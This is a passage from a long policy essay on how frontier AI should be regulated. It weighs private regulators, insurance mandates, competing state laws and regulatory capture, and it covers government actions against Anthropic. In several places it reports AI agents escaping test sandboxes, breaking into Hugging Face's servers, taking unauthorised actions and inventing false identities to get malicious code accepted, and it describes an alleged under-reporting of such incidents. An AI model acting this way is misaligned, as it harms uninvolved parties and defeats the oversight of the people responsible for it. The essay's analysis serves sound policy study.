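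Under Ball's proposal, if a private body loses its licence because it ignored one developer's violations, every developer it certified loses its protection from lawsuits. This gives developers a reason to avoid a body with a reputation for leniency, but the reason is weak if revocation is unlikely. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $5 million a year in delays, losing the protection would cost it $100 million, and the chance of revocation is 1 percent a year. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so the developer would still choose the lenient body.

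Revoking a regulator's license may also be difficult in an industry with so few companies. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators. With five developers and two regulators, closing one regulator would leave the other with a monopoly and several complicated new clients at once, so officials might well give the offending regulator another chance.

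Developers have some reason to want a strict assessor, because business customers may pay more for a model with a credible certificate. But those customers care mainly about faults that would hurt them, and have much less reason to pay for protecting strangers from a bioweapon.

### Assigned assessors and compulsory insurance

A government could keep private assessors but stop developers from choosing them. It might assign assessors at random and pay them from a levy on the industry, so that an assessor would gain nothing by pleasing a particular developer. Illinois's audit rule bars fees that depend on the result but still lets the developer hire the auditor. The drawback of random assignment is that a developer could not leave a slow or incompetent assessor, so the government would have to reward good work itself, for instance by giving more cases to the assessors that its own checks showed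 had missed the least.

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that approves a dangerous model has its own money at stake. Insurance requirements can stop an activity. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability cover. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost access to that cover, Iran's exports plummeted. But the tanker example does not show that insurers can tell a safe AI model from a dangerous one.

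Trout (2025), who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, examines when insurance reduces harm and when it increases it in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Insurance can make a company careless because someone else will pay for its accidents, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by inspecting the company, making it pay part of each loss or refusing cover until it improves its safeguards. Some insurers have done these things well, but others have underpriced risks to win customers, the same kind of leniency that critics fear from private regulators.

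Underpricing is especially hard to detect when losses are rare and enormous. A car insurer sees thousands of claims a year and can use them to correct its prices. Suppose five frontier developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing the $200 billion disaster described earlier. Fair premiums from all five would total $1 billion a year, so the insurer would need 200 years of premiums to pay one claim. The chance of no claim in the first ten years is 95 percent, so an insurer that charged a tenth of the fair premium would probably look successful for a decade. It would also have little reason to worry about the full $200 billion, because it could lose only its own capital.

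Trout proposes a narrow insurance mandate for the catastrophes that ordinary policies typically exclude. It would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the insured developers. Developers could not use a pure captive, an insurer that belongs to one company and covers only that company. Members of a mutual would share the cost of one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to watch the rest. But relying on one mutual would mean giving up competition between private regulators, the main attraction of Hadfield and Clark's plan, and the mutual's owners might all underestimate the same risk.

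Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that liability insurance will probably not work without liability. Ball's full protection would therefore undercut compulsory insurance, because a certified developer would owe nothing for most misuse by customers and its insurer would have few such claims to prevent. Ball's milder version would fit better, because insurers would still have a reason to prevent the largest disasters if protection ended at $500 million.

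### What the state keeps

A developer in a regulatory market can switch regulators without moving its offices, much as a subscriber could switch courts under polycentric law. Private regulators are competing legal orders to the extent that they write binding requirements and collect fines, but they compete only over methods and price. The government decides how much risk is acceptable, so a private regulator could not offer its clients a looser limit. The government also decides who may sell regulation and, under Hadfield and Clark's plan, requires every developer to buy it.

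Ball adds a second kind of competition by letting developers choose between certification and ordinary tort law. A developer's choice also affects people who had no part in it, because victims of misuse lose their claim against a certified developer. Ball's market in regulation therefore depends on the state's monopoly over law, since a legislature can impose that loss by statute on everyone in its territory, while a private court with only voluntary subscribers would struggle to impose it on people who hadn't subscribed.

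## Who learns faster what makes AI safe

Barnett's proposal for competing courts and Hadfield and Clark's proposal for private regulators both rest on the view that no central official can know enough to write good rules. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for this view in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay about economic planning. He pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper, for example, knows which vessels are about to sail half empty, but that fact would be out of date before a planner could act on it. Hayek later described competition as a discovery procedure, because it turns up facts that nobody would otherwise have found.

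Applied to regulators, the argument has three premises:

1. The facts that good rules depend on lie with many different people, and they keep changing.
2. A central body cannot gather those facts in time.
3. Rivalry between rule-makers shows which rules work.

If all three hold, several rival rule-makers should learn faster than one authority.

Barnett's version of the problem of knowledge has three parts, as Bove explains. The first is who should decide how to use a resource. Barnett would leave this to the person closest to it, since no official can absorb everything that person knows, however small the official's jurisdiction. The second is how to tell everyone in advance what the rules are. The third is how to turn general rules into guidance for particular actions, which judges do case by case as disputes arise. The second part favours fewer rulebooks over rivalry, since people can learn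 one set of rules more easily than five.

### Where the knowledge is

Knowledge about frontier AI is far more concentrated than knowledge about shipping. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, all from two companies, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. If whoever knows most about the model should make the decision, that is the developer.

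But developers don't know everything that matters. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI knew its models, but Hugging Face knew the servers they had broken into. Developers have disclosed some other breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

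The facts also change quickly. SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. They would let an agency update such definitions. This is a good argument for flexible rules but not for several regulators, because a single agency can update its rules too.

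The second premise is weaker because a regulator can question every frontier developer, which Hayek's planner could not do with shippers. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

The harder problem is that a company may not tell the regulator what it knows. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegation, and OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. If the allegation is true, OpenAI held all the missing facts, and the state learned of them by investigating. A second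 regulator would have helped only if it had been more willing to ask for them.

Some knowledge, such as an engineer's sense of which odd results matter, is also hard to put in a report. This is a stronger reason to have supervisors work inside companies, as Wills proposes, than to add legislatures.

### What an experiment in law needs

People can learn from rivalry between states only if the states' rules differ and the results are visible. Legislators then have to copy the rules that worked, not just those that were cheap or popular.

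A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, makes this precise. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies it to organisations. Leaving out changes within each organisation, the formula is:

Change in average performance = Cov(w, π) ÷ average w

Here π is how well each organisation performs and w is how much the organisation spreads. The covariance, Cov(w, π), is positive when better performers spread more. For laws, π could be the share of serious incidents that a rule prevents, and w could be the number of states that use the rule in the next round.

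Suppose four states have rules that prevent 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of serious incidents, an average of 50 percent. Each state then picks a rule to copy.

| How states choose | States using the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% rules afterwards | Covariance | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| They copy the two best rules | 0, 0, 2, 2 | +20 | 70% |
| Their choice has nothing to do with performance | 2, 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 50% |
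| They copy the two worst rules, perhaps because those are cheapest | 2, 2, 0, 0 | −20 | 30% |

The states copy one another equally in every row, but they learn only in the first. If all four had started with the same rule, copying could not have improved anything. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, describe the resulting trade-off for rule-makers: a distinct rule complicates matters for companies but may improve on existing rules, while a copied rule is simpler but entrenches them.

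### Why catastrophe is a poor teacher

The most important outcome of a frontier safety rule is whether it prevents a catastrophe, and catastrophes are too rare to compare. Suppose the risk is 1 percent a year. The chance of getting through n years without an event is then 0.99^n. To say with 95 percent confidence that the true risk is below 1 percent, an observer needs a run of quiet years so long that a 1 percent risk would produce it less than 5 percent of the time:

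n > ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298

That means 299 years without an event. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, it would take almost 3,000 years. Ten years without an event would show only that the risk is below about 26 percent a year. The calculation also holds only if the risk stays constant for three centuries, but developers release new models every few months.

More jurisdictions shorten the wait only if each is an independent trial. Fifty states would accumulate 300 state-years in six years, but when all 50 use the same model, a dangerous flaw is present in all of them at once, so those state-years count as something closer to six trials than 300.

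The states would also lack a control group. If a developer changes its model everywhere to satisfy the strictest state, people in the most lenient state get the same protection, and a comparison of the two states would wrongly suggest that the strict rule had no effect.

Comparing rules across developers is a better test than comparing them across states, because different developers train different models. Hadfield and Clark's plan has this advantage, since each private regulator would apply its own methods to its own clients, and competing legal orders could have it too. But five developers would supply only 50 developer-years of evidence in a decade. Careful companies might also choose the strict regulator, and its good record would then partly reflect their caution.

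### Learning from near misses

Near misses happen often enough for regulators to count. Suppose developers under one rule have 80 escapes from test environments in a year, and developers under another have 40 from the same number of tests. If escapes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. A regulator could therefore learn in a year which rule prevents more escapes. Whether that rule also prevents catastrophes depends on whether catastrophes have the same causes as escapes.

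But companies can report only the escapes they notice. If the developers with 40 escapes detect 90 percent of them, they report 36. If those with 80 detect 30 percent, they report 24 and look safer. A low count may also mean that companies did not report escapes they detected. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of securities filings, matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them, or 1.7 percent.

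Deliberate tests avoid much of this problem. In late July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models by giving them access to the internet. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions, spread over 10 of the 122 runs (about 8 percent). If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions is probably between 5 and 14 percent. In one case the agents invented false identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. A single public body got these results in four days, and needed neither a disaster nor a rival jurisdiction to do so.

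### From SB 1047 to three state laws

State legislators have certainly copied one another, but they have had few results to copy from.

California's SB 1047 would have made developers assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, according to Mission Local. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected in part to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to a California State Assembly analysis. Newsom then convened an expert working group, which studied existing research, historical cases and models and reported in June 2025. The next month Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow the group's recommendations.

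New York and Illinois then built on California's work. CSIS traces which provisions survived:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly | Added in July 2025, then removed | In the first version, then removed | Yearly |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | In the first version, then removed | Yes |
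| Test of size, besides computing power | Training cost of $100 million | Revenue of $500 million for the fullest duties | Began with training cost, ended with California's test | Same as California |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, so the decision cannot have rested on how California's law had worked. Illinois revived the yearly audit in SB 315, but the first audits will not begin until 2028. California moved in the same direction when Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, before any auditor had inspected anyone under the Illinois law. An earlier version of SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. As signed, it sets up a framework for independent audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, and a companion law creates a register of auditors.

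CSIS's history of state AI legislation shows that the states, which it calls laboratories of democracy, were mostly testing what could pass. The most demanding proposals failed, and those close to what companies already did became law. CSIS attributes the similarity between the laws to the same experts, legislators and companies taking part everywhere. Rules spread because governors and companies would accept them, and nobody had measured how much they improved safety. Legislators still learned which rules were politically acceptable, which may help Congress write a bill that can pass.

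Wiener now believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have advanced state policy by about two years. Nobody can check either claim because the bill never took effect. It differed most from the other rules, so the veto removed the best chance to compare different rules.

### What the first laws have revealed

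SB 53 had its first serious test in summer 2026. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the July attack the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish. But an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

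Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why a developer may not have to report an incident. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think that last condition would be the hardest to meet. They also object that a developer often can't tell whether the conditions hold without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt.

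All three states use the same definition, so they tested only one idea, and it failed. California learned of the failure only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish what happened. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

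There is little sign yet of the "continuous feedback loop" that Brookings expected from SB 53's framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks were still limited, and that no standardised audits existed.

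Without agreement on what a framework requires, nobody can tell whether the company followed it or whether it worked. For example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

Frameworks also change without readers noticing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For each material change, Zhu checked whether a reader could learn from the developer's own account of the revision that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. In the eight revisions that came with an account, a reader could not learn this for 64 percent of material changes. The figure falls to 30 percent on a more lenient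 count, which accepts an account that only names the type of commitment affected.

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers were also less open about these changes, 70 percent of which failed the strict test, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, deleted the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that accelerates research, but announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

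The strict rate was 60 percent for revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent afterwards. With only three revisions before and five after, this is almost no evidence about the law's effect, though there is no sign of improvement. The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because language models did much of the coding and no second person coded the changes independently. But the finding is a serious problem for Illinois-style audits, because an auditor who sees only the current framework will treat every quiet weakening as the new standard. Zhu would require developers to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework.

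Compliance costs should be easier to observe than safety, but the evidence on them is also thin. OpenAI says its new safeguards required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A regulator would need to know what each safeguard cost and how many escapes it prevented.

### Would one regulator see more?

A body that receives every developer's reports can notice patterns that no single company would. If five developers each have an agent escape once a year through the same kind of software tool, each company may dismiss its own case as a fluke, but the body with all five reports would see a common weakness.

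From 2027 three states could in principle do this separately, since the same developers will report to each of them. Winter and Bullock doubt that states have the capacity to process detailed reports securely, and would give that work to the federal government. Arnold and Llerena add that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary. An official trying to learn from the Hugging Face attack would want to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had and how long OpenAI took to detect the breach. Some state laws also limit officials' freedom to share what developers tell them about internal use of their models.

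Europe's AI Office already has one advantage of a central body. Zhu notes that companies that signed the EU's code must send the office every framework update within five business days, so it could measure silent revision for all of them.

A public authority could also set the terms of its own investigation. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's breakout only because the company let them. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead regulators because their reports create a written record, but that seems too optimistic if nobody checks the record.

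But regulators can pool reports without a single body writing the rules. Fifteen states have already joined in demanding information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. Reports made under different rules could then go into a common pool. If thieves copied a model's weights without hurting anyone, the pool would get a report from Europe even though the three American states do not require one. A single regulator using the states' definition would not receive that report.

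A single regulator could still run better experiments than the states can. It could require different safeguards on different training runs, assigned at random, and count the escapes under each safeguard. A few developers might supply hundreds of trials a year, with a proper control group. But the regulator would have to keep varying its rules even after officials came to favour one of them. Once it applied the same safeguard to every run, it would have nothing to compare that safeguard with, and there would be no results from other regulators to reveal a mistake.

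## Whose interests regulators serve

A regulator that knows which safeguards work may still have reasons to leave them out of its rules. One is what Barnett calls the problem of partiality, which is that people favour their own interests and those of people close to them. Officials are as partial as anyone else, so he expects a territorial monopoly to attract abuse.

The incentive argument against a single regulator is that an official who writes a bad rule keeps the same salary and suffers almost none of the harm. People subject to the rule cannot switch to another regulator, so the official doesn't lose them either. The regulated companies study every draft, because each has far more at stake than any one member of the public.

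In the earlier example, a safeguard costing $50 million a year would prevent expected harm of $200 million a year, or about 59 cents for each of 340 million Americans. A developer that persuades the regulator to drop the safeguard saves $50 million a year, so it can afford a team of lobbyists. Hardly anyone else would spend an afternoon opposing the change to avoid a loss of 59 cents.

But some of officials' incentives work against the industry. An official who approves a model that helps someone kill thousands of people will be publicly blamed, whereas if the official holds back a model that would have found a new drug, the patients who needed it will never know. An official who mainly fears blame will therefore be too strict, while one who hopes for a job with a developer will be too lenient. These incentives are a reason to distrust a single regulator, but they don't show which way it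 will err.

### Capture and how to recognise it

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and use it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. He tested this by comparing the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where trucks competed less with railways, as he would expect if the limits reflected the strength of each interest group.

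The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, is a well-known example of capture of a single national regulator. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled service between states, and approved none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control and charged roughly half as much for similar distances. The fares in this second jurisdiction showed how much the board's rules were costing passengers, and the comparison helped persuade Congress to deregulate fares and routes in 1978. But most of the large airlines opposed deregulation and lost, which Stigler's theory does not explain well.

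Daniel Carpenter and David Moss think that scholars conclude too easily that a regulator has been captured. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they ask scholars to show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and that deliberate action by the industry caused the shift. A rule that happens to suit large companies does not meet this test. Carpenter had shown in earlier work on drug approval that a regulator may treat established firms more favourably simply because it knows them better.

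Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the regulation's benefit to the public but does not eliminate it. Abolishing a regulator makes sense only when capture is strong.

California and New York removed outside audit requirements from their frontier AI bills before passing them. A critic who calls this regulatory capture would have to show that the audits would have served the public and that legislators dropped the requirements under pressure from developers. Even then it would be weak capture, since the public still gained published frameworks and incident reports.

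### Capturing one regulator or all of them

Suppose avoiding a safeguard is worth $50 million to a developer, and winning over a regulator costs $20 million in lobbying and donations. With a single regulator, the developer gains $30 million. If three regulators can each require the safeguard, the developer has to win over all three, which costs $60 million and is no longer worthwhile.

If the developer can choose which of the three regulators to obey, it needs to win over only one, and it will pick the cheapest. If the other two would cost $10 million and $5 million, the developer spends $5 million and comes out $45 million ahead. Adding regulators to such a system makes capture easier, because the developer has more chances of finding a weak one.

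These results reverse when a lobby wants to keep a product off the market. If any single regulator can block a model, the professions that Ball expects to lobby against AI need to persuade only one.

| | Lobby wants lenient rules | Lobby wants a product blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | Must win over that regulator | Must win over that regulator |
| Several, each able to block | Must win over all | Needs only one |
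| Several, and the firm chooses | Needs only one | Must win over all |

Small regulators may also be easier to influence. James Madison argued in *Federalist No. 10* (1787) that one faction can dominate a small society more easily than a large one. A state emergency office with a few AI specialists would have trouble contesting a developer's technical claims. A lobby also does not have to win over every regulator if a higher body can override them. For example, a developer that dislikes three states' rules can try to persuade Congress to override them.

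### American banks and their supervisors

Before the 2008 financial crisis, an American bank could choose its main supervisor by choosing its type of charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised national banks, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised federally chartered savings institutions, and state banks were supervised by their state and a federal agency. The OCC and the OTS were funded by fees from the institutions they supervised, so each lost income when a large institution left.

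Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, moved its bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in March 2007. The OTS also supervised Washington Mutual, whose fees supplied 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue. A Senate subcommittee reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008, but that the office did little to make the bank correct them. The bank failed in September 2008 with about $307 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history.

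The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation insured the bank's deposits and had reason to worry, but the OTS resisted its requests to examine loan files. A second regulator gave little protection here because the first could keep it away from the evidence. Congress abolished the OTS in 2010 and restricted charter changes by banks under serious enforcement orders.

People disagree about how much the choice of supervisor contributed to the crisis. Countrywide switched after it had already made many of its worst loans, and Washington Mutual had been under the OTS for years. Citigroup's main bank answered to the OCC and still needed a rescue. The economist Richard Rosen studied earlier switches in *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003) and found that competition between bank regulators was mostly beneficial, partly because it let them specialise.

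The best evidence on differences in strictness comes from banks that did not switch. Many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, so *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, could compare both on the same bank. It found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones. The leniency seemed to come from concern for the local economy and, to some extent, from having fewer resources. The paper found no support for the explanation that state examiners were hoping for jobs in banking.

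A state could be lenient with an AI developer for the same honest reasons. The alternating examinations suggest a remedy, since a bank with a lenient state supervisor was still examined by a federal one. The OTS case suggests that the second examiner also needs its own access to the evidence and its own power to act.

### When a government turns its powers against a developer

A regulator strong enough to resist developers can also punish one the government dislikes. The best-documented case began as a contract dispute in autumn 2025, when the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

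The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, although the second treated it as essential. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military.

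The department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and had identified no supply chain risk before March. Its entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum, which it produced after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The department used two statutes, and two courts reached opposite results.

| | District court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
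|---|---|---|
| What the statute covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, since its training restricts what Claude will do |
| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was the contract dispute |
| Hearing needed beforehand? | Yes | No, a later one was enough |
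| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but held that motives did not matter under this statute. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

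Those powers covered government purchasing, but in June 2026 the Department of Commerce used one closer to safety regulation. Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, relays a report that officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on 12 June and told it to withdraw two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a national security threat they did not describe. A source said the government had already tested the models and approved Fable's release. By 5:30 p.m. the department had sent a letter imposing export controls, which required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model, so Anthropic took both offline.

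The US government said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

The June order is weaker evidence of political misuse than the February one. The government named a real safety concern and also persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. But a company given 90 minutes' notice and no explanation could hardly tell a good-faith emergency order from a vindictive one.

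State officials can misuse power too. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly ranked President Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested the answers might violate state consumer law.

### Which safeguards would help

Court review after the fact is a slow protection. The district court ruled six months after the February announcement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The June controls ended before ordinary litigation could have resolved a challenge to them.

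If the government had needed a judge's approval first, it would have had to describe the June threat to the judge. This requirement would cause delay when the danger is real, though courts can issue temporary orders quickly and Congress could set a deadline of hours. A precise definition would also have helped. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the California court had reasonably found no bad motive, so the second designation would probably have failed too if both statutes had required an adversary.

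A company with two designations against it has to defeat both, while the government "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. Congress could address this by making one procedure the only lawful way to suspend a model, as the FRONTIER Act would for catastrophic risk. But this would probably not stop a ban on government purchases, because a purchasing ban doesn't suspend the model for other customers.

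Adding regulators does not help a developer in this position. California could not have lifted the June controls, and each extra authority that can block a model is another that can abuse that power. Anthropic still had other customers after the exclusion, and the D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. A company that loses the government as a customer can still sell to others, but a government that controls permission to train or release models can shut it out of the whole market. The supervision that Wills proposes would therefore need stronger protections than procurement law provides.

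### The White House and Utah's HB 286

Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan and to report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that minors could foreseeably use would also have had to publish a child protection plan. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican, and Republicans hold the majority in Utah's legislature. A House committee approved the bill without dissent.

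On 12 February 2026 the White House sent Utah a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda without saying which provision was at fault. The bill's Senate sponsor told KUER (2026) that the White House had raised national security concerns, but did not explain them. The bill died in the Senate without a vote, which Fiefia attributes to the administration's intervention, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*.

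More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states objected on 3 March, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They pointed out that the president's December order had exempted child safety laws from its campaign against state rules. In their *State Lawmaker Letter Let States Legislate on AI* (2026), they offer to work on consistency but suspect that the administration wanted to prevent legislation altogether. A White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children.

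The memo gives no reasons, so it does not prove that AI companies had captured the White House. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the industry caused the White House to oppose the bill. The memo does show that fifty state legislatures are less independent than one might expect from their number. The White House had no legal power to stop the bill, but a president has influence over legislators of the same party. That influence did not stop Democratic-led Illinois from passing its own act. If such pressure works mainly within the president's party, the surviving laws will come mostly from states governed by the other party and will probably overlook the same problems that party does.

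The intervention also had a limited political effect. Broadband Breakfast reports that Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a June primary, 69.5 percent to 30.5. He can bring the bill back in 2027, whereas a federal law preempting it would have bound Utah until Congress changed that law.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a small number of congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes its main terms. The Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal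 body could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models and hire registered independent evaluators, who would report any imminent danger to the department within 72 hours. It would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

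Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Critics did not think Anthropic's leaked draft bill was strong enough to justify preemption. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that Anthropic seemed more afraid of a government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of one unable to enforce them against anybody. Charlie Bullock, quoted in the same post, called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft gave officials almost no power to write rules and a weaker power to shut models down, but he thought its terms on auditors' access to information were better.

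Bullock also offered a less suspicious explanation. Someone who takes safety seriously might still weaken those powers because they are the ones a president who disliked a particular developer could most easily abuse. Anthropic had experienced something close to this twice in the previous eight months. But a company trying to escape strict oversight would ask for much the same changes, so the motive can't be inferred from the text alone. The judge's approval directly protects against abuse. Removing most rulemaking also limits abuse, but it has a serious drawback, since developers would set most of their own standards. Preempting state audits does nothing to restrain a hostile president.

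Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to clarify that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

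The episode shows how central authority can help a lobbyist, since Anthropic could have displaced rules in California, New York and Illinois by persuading one legislature. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Publicity was a partial check, since the promise to revise the draft came within days of the leak. Lobbyists who approached fifty states separately might attract less attention in each.

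### Money in the 2026 elections

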